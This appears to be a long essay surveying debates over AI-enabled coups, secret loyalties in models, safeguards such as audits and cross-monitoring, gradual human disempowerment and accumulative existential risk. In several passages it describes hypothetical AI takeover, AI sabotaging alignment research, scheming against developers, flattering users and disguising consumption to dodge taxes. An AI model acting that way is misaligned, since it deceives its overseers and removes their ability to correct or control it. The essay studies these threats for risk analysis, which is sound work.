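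Drago and Laine's own examples show that a state living on resource income needn't neglect its people. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were desperately poor in the 1970s and later earned similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Norway, which they also count as a rentier state, is among the best places in the world to live, and it was a democracy long before it found oil.

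Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to share partly by judging what threatens their power. If so, the intelligence curse and the coup argument are more worrying together than separately. An oil-rich ruler may pay for hospitals out of fear of a revolt, but a ruler with a robot army would have less to fear. However, Drago and Laine also partly credit moral and political changes since the Enlightenment for how well states treat people, and those changes might last even if the tax base disappears.

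They propose three responses. The first is better defences against AI-related catastrophes, which would weaken the case for central control of AI. The second is for developers to build AI that makes workers more useful and, later, AI that answers to individual users. The third is for governments to make their institutions more democratic while voters still have the leverage to insist on it.

### Whether a coup-maker could trust the AI

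Anyone planning an AI-enabled coup would have to trust the AI, and Filan found some hope in this. If a company could build a system that hid its true loyalty from everyone else, the system might also be hiding something from the company. An executive who was 95% sure of the system's loyalty would still be taking a 5% chance of handing the country to a machine. People who run AI companies already have comfortable lives, which gives them less reason to take that risk.

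Davidson wasn't convinced that fear of misalignment would deter a plotter. He argued that the company would have run its own tests, probably better ones than outsiders could, and that results good enough for it to sell the system might also be good enough for a plotter. But he conceded that a plotter would want to push AI into the army faster than a cautious company otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could stop some coups.

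The fear that AI will turn on its users can only deter people who feel it, though. A president who wrongly believed that the army's robots were loyal could carry out a successful coup and lose power to the robots later. Forethought concludes that people could use AI to seize power whether or not researchers learn to align it. If researchers do, AI is less likely to take over, but a would-be dictator who knows about their success has one less reason to hesitate.

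### Whether rival developers would prevent it

A group that used AI to seize power might face opponents with equally good AI. Forethought agrees that several leading developers are much safer than one. An army could buy AI from more than one of them and have the systems monitor each other. With a single dominant developer, there might be nobody else with AI good enough to inspect its products, and the developer's own AI could be compromised.

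Competition helps less against a head of state. A rival's AI might be just as clever, but as Davidson pointed out, nobody else can install software on government-owned robots or give an AI the legal powers of a ministry. Rivalry between countries could even increase the danger by pushing armies to automate before they have proper safeguards.

A balance of power may not last, either. Amodei worries that each generation of AI will help design the next, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Even if several countries remained equally matched, each could still use AI against its own population, much as the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* each oppress their own people. Rivalry between countries is therefore better protection against one group ruling the world than against a group ruling its own country.

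Forethought accepts that centralising AI development in a single project might reduce the pressure to race, lead to more spending on safety and make it harder for foreign governments to steal the technology. It still opposes centralisation unless other risks make it necessary.

### How the risk compares with AI takeover

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups are probably the second most important risk from AI, after AI takeover. He thinks an extra person would do more good working to prevent coups than working to prevent takeover, because so few people work on preventing coups. He also ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed diseases, since very few people want to kill everyone, whereas many want power and some of them will control advanced AI. He said that he hadn't thought about this comparison in depth.

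The case depends largely on how long the new regime would last, since only a permanent one would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to control of the whole world, and that AI could go on pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely. Past dictators have died, quarrelled with their allies or lost wars. An AI workforce would protect a regime from some of these dangers, but whether it could do so for centuries is speculation.

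### Safeguards and company rules

Forethought thinks safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Its main proposals, and the problems with them, are roughly as follows.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several people | The law may be unclear, particularly in a constitutional crisis |
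| Secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models and training data, and buy military AI from several developers | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking |
| Exclusive access | Share powerful AI with employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties | Wider access to some abilities could help terrorists or hostile states |

A determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that some people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power wouldn't go to the trouble of creating one. It also argues that powerful people who don't know who will win have a reason to support protections against whoever does, but that argument won't persuade someone who already expects to win.

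A harder problem is who decides what the rules mean. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading, it might act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought has no neat solution and recommends testing AI in advance on a huge number of strange and controversial cases.

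In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a set of rules for its AI model, Claude. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument. In less obvious cases, it has to judge whether someone is seeking power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. If Claude becomes persuaded that it would be good for one group to gain outsized power, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

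*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, calls Anthropic's constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind and describes the way it encourages refusal as especially striking. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a constitution is supposed to limit a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's doesn't set out to do this.

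The objection matters here because Anthropic writes the rules, trains the model and can change both. Askell and colleagues also note that training may not always produce the behaviour they want, and that the document covers Claude's general-access models but not every specialised one. A model's refusal to help with a coup offers little protection if the plotters can use another model that will help. Forethought therefore wants outside audits, and security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from obtaining a model without safeguards.

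Amodei agrees that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't adequate for AI companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, manipulate public opinion through their products or let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. He would ban governments from aiming mass surveillance and propaganda at their own citizens, and make sure that no handful of people could operate a drone army alone. But he also wants democracies to have AI, including military AI, powerful enough to defeat autocracies. That would give the technology to heads of state and generals, who are among the people Forethought considers most likely to misuse it.

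## The objection that misalignment and concentrated power explain the danger

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025 after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He had not come across a scenario that did not depend on misaligned AI, left every human without power, including presidents and chief executives, and was about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup.

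The best-known stories tend to fail one of these conditions. In Critch's Production Web, everyone loses, but the companies' software seems to pursue objectives that the owners don't share. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient, but it leaves some people in charge, at least for a while. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

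That guess isn't based on a calculation, and a tenth of a large risk can still be large. If the other outcomes had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to Davidson that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, even if it doesn't match the worst ones. Davidson agreed and softened his summary.

### Who would receive the income

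Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose economic influence along with their wages. Davidson replies that people also own capital, such as shares, land and machines, and that somebody will collect the profits when machines do all the work. If AI systems own nothing and earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition might push wages down to subsistence, because companies can quickly build more chips. Subsistence for an AI is the cost of its computing power. If AI systems earn more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

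An invented country of 100 people shows what this would mean. Workers receive 60 of its 100 units of yearly income in equal wages, and owners of capital receive the other 40. Ten large owners hold 70% of the capital, forty small owners hold 30%, and the other fifty people hold none. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, and humans no longer earn wages.

| Case | Ten large owners | Forty small owners | Fifty people without capital | AI systems |
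|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 34 | 36 | 30 | 0 |
| AI earns nothing | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| AI earns 100, all of it spent on running costs | 630 | 270 | 0 | 100 |
| AI earns 600, and the state takes 60% and shares it equally | 316 | 264 | 180 | 240 |

People as a group receive at least 76% of all income in every case, so Davidson's claim about humanity as a whole follows from his assumptions. But the fifty people without capital get nothing in two of the three automated cases, although the country is ten times richer. In the last case, each of them gets 3.6 units, all from the state, instead of 0.6. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, and that the economics point strongly towards concentration among humans.

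AI investment advice would not necessarily help those who start with little. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate, and today's distribution of wealth will become permanent. The distribution could also become more unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because big funds can hire better managers. If the ten large owners in the example earned 7% a year, the forty small owners earned 5%, and all reinvested everything, the ten would hold about 80% of the capital after thirty years, up from 70%.

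Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. This would help the fifty, provided the government set it up while it still had a reason to care about them.

Solving alignment could make the concentration of power worse. Forethought fears that it could embolden would-be dictators, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that plausibly nobody can be trusted with control of a fully aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity.

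### Whether owners would keep their share

Davidson's example depends on owners keeping what they have. Kulveit doubts that they would, and cites the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, whose decline *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) describes. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, so they should have been in a perfect position to benefit. Within one or two centuries they were marginal or irrelevant. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

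Beren argues that buying a slice of everything, as an aristocrat could in theory have done, is hard even now, because index funds cover established companies and most of the growth in a revolution happens in new ones. Owners also know less about a new business than the people running it, so they can't capture all the value it creates. If they lost 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they would have 0.99^*n* of their original share after *n* rounds, which is half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Beren thinks the old owners' losses are probably above 50% a round, and at 50% their share would fall below a tenth in four rounds. They could still be getting richer, so this would be relative disempowerment.

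The arithmetic shows how new owners can displace old ones, as industrialists displaced aristocrats, but not that the new owners will be machines. David Duvenaud pointed out in the discussion of Davidson's notes that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Duvenaud thought that the few AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and exploit their position very quickly, but the other participant didn't see why people with the same access and equally good AI couldn't keep up. This part of the exchange favours Davidson, because barriers to investment would mostly enrich the humans who already have access.

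AI systems could end up with the money only if they had some way to keep it. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to allow this, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profits. Beren also sees little economic incentive to build AI agents that are independent of human instructions, though people might create them by mistake or gradually give them more autonomy. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects that people will best achieve their goals by giving an AI the goal and resources and letting it act on its own, and that anyone who insists on staying involved will lose to people who don't. Mowshowitz may well be right about supervision, but an AI can run a company without owning it, as human managers already do.

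Duvenaud and Davidson also disagreed about subsistence wages. Duvenaud thought Davidson's argument would also prove that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, since humans could multiply until they too lived at subsistence. Davidson answered that an AI with no savings has little to spend on what it wants, and that the AI economy's human owners would want it to supply them, whereas nobody runs the human economy to supply monkeys. Duvenaud replied that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition and use the surplus to grow, and that an AI could dodge taxes by disguising its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems want, and conceded that their wages would probably stay a little above subsistence.

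The best reply to the capital argument begins with Kulveit's point that property rights, which people in Britain or America tend to see as very stable, exist only while a government enforces them. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does now, when property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Once nobody earns wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position. Owning capital is therefore poor protection against a government that no longer needs its citizens, though this doesn't show that governments will seize anything.

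### Whether money would protect human culture

If people keep most of the money, Davidson expects them to keep their influence over culture too. AI may produce nearly everything people watch and read, but humans will still be the customers. He acknowledges that some products exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects the people who fall for them to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing.

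Kulveit thinks this argument ignores where people's preferences come from. Culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He says, for example, that people in India and Pakistan who are paid small sums to argue about politics from anonymous Twitter accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, despite having less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. He offered no evidence of how large that influence is. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his power, so there is still some selection against them.

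Ownership may be weaker protection than Davidson suggests. Duvenaud asked why humans already produce clickbait. Someone can own shares in a company that floods the internet with junk without wanting to live in the resulting culture, and the company will continue as long as it is profitable. This could happen even if all the AI systems involved did exactly what their owners asked.

### Whether the people in charge could lose power too

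Even if most people lost their influence, some people would still run the governments and the AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of a few companies would be disempowered if their AI was aligned. They would want truthful AI and could get it, so they would learn what was coming. There would be only dozens of them, dealing with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

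Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control such organisations. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them, and he expects institutional AI to be loyal to the institution. If a government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson wonders why leaders wouldn't notice that officials were approving whatever the AI proposed and change its goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the people, as states are formally supposed to do. Neither has much evidence, because no government has yet handed over enough of its work to AI to test their views.

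Krueger thinks leaders might give up power knowingly. Someone could accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI do as it pleased afterwards. If enough people took such deals, the others would have to follow to keep up. Leaders might also agree that cooperation would benefit them all but fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson said that this story involved misalignment, because a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented the leader's interests. Krueger denied this, but said the main worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, and competition might then stop people from using the safe version even though they knew how to build it.

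Davidson tried to make the opposing case himself by imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds more selling products made from their models. Companies supply the AI that customers prefer, which flatters them and plays down long-term risks. To stay competitive, people rely on AI systems that don't seek power but divert more than 99% of the value they create to goals of their own. Anyone who wants to see this can, but others take warnings as personal attacks. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

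Davidson is doubtful partly because AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person. If those AIs were reasonably well aligned, they would probably solve the problem. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This argument assumes that more research can solve alignment, and Davidson admits that the problem might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and does more complicated things.

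### Whether faithful advisers would warn people in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in an exchange about the paper. If each person could have an AI that faithfully served them, the leaders of a company or ministry would ask their AIs about the likely effects of a reorganisation before going ahead. If the AIs predicted that the leaders would all lose control, they would choose something else. Greenblatt thinks this requires no coordination or public spirit, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power. A rival might deceive some of them, but that would be a human power grab.

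One reply to Greenblatt describes two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same, but its people insist on staying in charge. Team A wins because it has no such restriction, but its people are no longer in control.

Greenblatt answered that humans can stay in charge without giving up much competitive strength. Team B's AI can compete just as hard as team A's and let the humans decide later how to use the winnings. In the meantime it only has to keep them alive, and feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output. So if alignment is solved, team B should win almost half the time.

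If alignment isn't solved, team B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that the team's initial lead was equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety with a 50% chance of success. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6, compared with 1/2 before. That is a serious loss, but Greenblatt would call it a failure of alignment. The calculation also assumes that team B spends time on safety only once. If every new generation of AI needed another month, its chances would keep shrinking, and Greenblatt identified this as a central point of disagreement.

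The argument about advisers also assumes that people ask the right questions and listen to the answers. Duvenaud asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. He recommended a list of examples by the researcher Steve Byrnes, who calls the pattern a law of "conservation of wisdom", meaning that people who lack wisdom won't gain it from an AI that only follows their preferences. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. Kulveit imagined an AI that told a citizen the government needed radical reform, then explained that it couldn't legally help and offered mental health advice instead.

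Davidson thought advisers were more likely to warn people about a future in which everybody died than about one that was only much worse than it could have been. That seems right, and it means the advisers would protect people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

### Three things that would have to go wrong

Another critic of the paper listed three properties of today's world that make complete disempowerment unlikely:

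- AI developers can prevent their systems from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements, if they want to.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- No global war breaks out that could destroy humanity or use up its resources indefinitely.

The critic was not sure that the three properties would last. They put the chance that AI capable of replacing humans would scheme against its developers at perhaps 20%, and the chance that it would lie outrageously for other reasons at perhaps 10%. They also agreed that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe would make any lost property hard to recover. But losing one would be disastrous in many other scenarios too, so they would rather protect the properties directly than try to redesign society.

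A co-author of the paper replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the three protections failing completely. Businesses and propagandists do much of their harm without outright lies. AI systems could gain decision-making power in practice without legal rights, and the co-author expected this protection to weaken first. Many chief executives already don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. The critic answered that shareholders still receive the profits, and asked how they would lose their purchasing power. The critic also asked why a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop an economy that built golden statues of AI gods while people starved. The critic wanted a simple story in which every step was plausible and no human ended up rich, but the exchange didn't produce one.

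### Kings who lost their power

The British monarchy is Kulveit's favourite evidence that formal power can become empty. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of control over these taxes and could spend the money, whereas today's king has neither power. By analogy, people could remain the legal owners of companies and nominal rulers of states while AI made all the decisions.

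A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II deposed after they defied Parliament. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they had seen what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the modern equivalent would be AI seizing a few countries violently and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an AI takeover.

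The same commenter thought that ideas had played some part. Most of the best writers were commoners. Kings and nobles read their work, and some were sincerely persuaded by it. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI writers might similarly persuade people to hand over power. However, wit would no longer be scarce, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-generated content, it might be about as entertaining as the rest.

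Another commenter argued that medieval kings had been useful to the nobility because a royal court could settle disputes between lords without much bloodshed, and that this justification disappeared when kings started to gather real power for themselves. This version supports Kulveit's argument better, since the king's position weakened when he stopped serving a purpose for others. But in every version, the power went to other people who wanted it. The history shows that a title can outlast the authority behind it, but it gives much less support to the idea that everyone could lose power at once.

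### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit thinks much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "aligned". If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible, he believes people could still lose control gradually. If it is one that carries out what humanity as a whole would want after knowing more and thinking longer, he agrees that they couldn't. But the second definition makes the objection true almost automatically, because a world where people had lost control against their wishes would count as misaligned.

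Davidson doesn't rely on that definition. He says that even under Kulveit's first definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, as long as the AI resolved conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person. So he and Kulveit also disagree about what people would do with obedient AI. But Davidson's argument requires more than obedience. The AI systems that leaders actually use must serve those leaders personally, tell them unwelcome truths about the distant future, and cost little enough that competitors don't abandon them. A developer could satisfy Kulveit's first definition with an AI that does none of this, such as one that flatters users to increase sales.

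Alignment may also be a matter of degree. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and an AI bargaining over what they produce together. Both sides benefit only if the AI cares enough about people, and how much is enough depends on how independent it is, how strong its bargaining position is, and how much a conflict would harm the humans. An AI that cares about a measurable substitute for human welfare is less aligned in the bargain than it appears. In the model, humans end up worse off than their baseline when the AI has a strong bargaining position and no concern for them, even if it depends on them completely. This result challenges Kulveit's view that being needed protects people.

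Kulveit's argument therefore requires "aligned" to mean that AI follows the instructions of a developer or an institution, whatever the effect on everyone else, while Davidson's requires it to mean that AI looks after the long-term interests of particular people, including their interest in staying in control. Davidson's argument applies to the fifty people without capital, and not only to the ten large owners, if those fifty also have such AI and enough money or political power to act on its advice.

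## Whether AI is an existential risk of its own kind

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether gradual disempowerment differs from other dangers of AI. Other critics doubt that AI threatens human control in any new way, or think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics and defenders often talk past each other, partly because a risk can be distinct in at least four senses:

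- *Cause*: something new produces the danger.
- *Mechanism*: the harm comes about through a different process.
- *Outcome*: the world ends up in a different state.
- *Remedy*: people have to do something about it that they wouldn't otherwise do.

A risk can be distinct in some of these senses and not in others. A pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident has a different cause from one that starts with an infected animal, but it spreads the same way and can kill as many people. Vaccines help against both, while laboratory inspections prevent only the accident.

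### Markets and corporations as older machines

In 2017, Elon Musk warned American governors that AI threatened civilisation. He had also described a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself and ends up trying to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that corporations already behave this way, pursuing growth without remorse or insight. He thought technology executives imagined a ruthless superintelligence because they ran ruthless businesses.

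*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the argument that corporations are the real superintelligent AI to arguing that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build one. The objection seems fair, because neither a likeness between corporations and a dangerous AI nor a theory about why executives fear such an AI shows that it is impossible.

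An internet joke depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, behind a smiling mask. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. They describe each as a vast, impersonal system that condenses what many people know into a usable form. The price of coffee, for example, sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know about it, and a language model does something similar with text. *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi's note on the essay, calls language models recent and still minor members of this family.

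This comparison makes it hard to claim that AI would be a wholly separate cause. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect competition between firms and between states to push people aside, and that competition is much older than AI. But the mechanism would be different, because markets and bureaucracies have always depended on people. When power looms replaced weavers, the mills still needed mechanics, managers and customers. Those who consider AI a risk of its own kind say it is the first technology that could replace people in every role that gives them influence. That is a forecast, since today's companies still depend on people.

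The comparison also suggests some remedies, because unions, courts and regulators have restrained corporations before. But those remedies might fail if governments and employers no longer needed people.

### AI as something that makes other dangers worse

AI might instead be what Ord calls a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) examines how AI could worsen other dangers without reaching human-level intelligence. An arms race over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers and take money and attention away from work on other threats. Social media algorithms that spread false claims could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or to agree on what to do about climate change. AI could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

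Companies may become harder to govern too. In February 2021, Australia proposed a law that would make platforms pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The dispute shows that a company can pressure a government by withholding a service that people rely on, although AI played only an indirect part.

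Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify plausible causal links but don't estimate how strong they are. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, so their analysis can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. As a risk factor, AI would make existing kinds of disaster more likely rather than add a new one, since a nuclear winter is the same disaster whatever started the war. Many of the remedies would also be familiar, such as arms control and public health.

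But AI can be both a risk factor and a risk in itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that a stable, repressive regime that relied on AI surveillance would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. They cite research that found such surveillance spreading in every major region of the world, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. Surveillance can exist without a permanent dictatorship, though, and they don't say how likely such a dictatorship is.

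### Small harms that build up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes a middle view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The "decisive" hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some shock causes a permanent collapse.

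Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings are everywhere, and hackers can get into household devices. A cyberattack cuts off power across three continents, markets crash, and riots break out. Governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

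An invented example shows why weaker resilience matters. Suppose only a once-in-1,000-years shock could destroy a healthy civilisation. The chance of at least one such shock in fifty years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If AI weakens society so much that a once-in-a-century shock is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The shock might be a solar storm that has nothing to do with AI, yet AI would account for most of the risk. Here it matters little whether one calls AI a risk or a risk factor.

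Kasirzadeh's collapse differs from gradual disempowerment as well as from takeover, as the following comparison shows.

| | Decisive takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Many AI systems that each do a job better or more cheaply than people |
| Spread | Rapidly, through almost every part of society | Through particular groups of institutions, whose problems then make one another worse | Through competition between firms and between states |
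| Ending | AI rules, or humanity dies out | Civilisation breaks down and can't recover | Civilisation may flourish, but people have little say in it |
| Remedy | Central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | Many regulators that share data and watch for combined effects | Measures that preserve people's influence |

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. However, those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects would be permanent. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and this is the least supported part of the scenario.

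Risk that builds up slowly may need a different kind of remedy. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a problem raised by another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. But if the risk accumulates, no single AI product raises the chance of disaster by much, so a government could approve every product and still face disaster. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring combined effects across sectors, but nobody yet knows which thresholds to watch for.

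### Whether the subject distracts from present harms

Kasirzadeh thinks disinformation and job losses could be part of an existential risk, but many critics think concern about existential risk competes with concern about such harms. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued that people should focus on the harm AI really causes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' preoccupation with existential risk can leave them "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

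The claim that existential risk from AI is a distraction is about remedies, specifically whether work on a future catastrophe leaves less time and money for present problems. Whether AI has a separate cause, mechanism or outcome is a different question, because attention to a danger can crowd out other problems whether or not the danger is real. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that regulators have to deal with both present problems and future catastrophe anyway, and would do so more efficiently together.

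In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into four supposed effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about existential risk. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks and signed several about current problems such as deepfakes.

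Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Their evidence about politics is also mostly examples, and one governor's decisions can't show how legislators in general divide their time.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. Some participants read five items about existential risks, some read five about immediate harms, some read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various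 outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The effects of reading about existential risk were as follows, with a dash where the paper reports no comparable result.

| Rating | February 2024: 3,000 people in the US | May 2024: 3,000 people in the US and UK | June 2024: 4,800 people in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
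| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the table shows significance after correcting for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

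This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But critics are mostly worried about laws, research funding and news coverage, none of which the experiments measured. The public could care as much as ever about biased software while parliament spent its time on superintelligence.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Gradual disempowerment would affect all three long before any catastrophe, so campaigners might find it easier to explain than an AI takeover.

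### How strong the case for catastrophe is

Other critics think the case for catastrophe is weak. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two well-known warnings from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both depend on AI rapidly improving itself, becoming superintelligent and turning out to be lethally misaligned. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned both the rapid self-improvement and the assumption that advanced AI would seek power. These objections do little to weaken the case for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't rely on rapid self-improvement or power-seeking AI.

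The philosopher Leonard Dung has set out an argument for catastrophe in explicit steps so that critics can say which one they reject. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, meaning that people will no longer be able to determine their own future. The argument doesn't need an explosion of self-improvement, and it has four main premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity.
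2. If they are able to, somebody will.
3. If somebody does, at least one AI with this capability will be misaligned.
4. If so, at least one such misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

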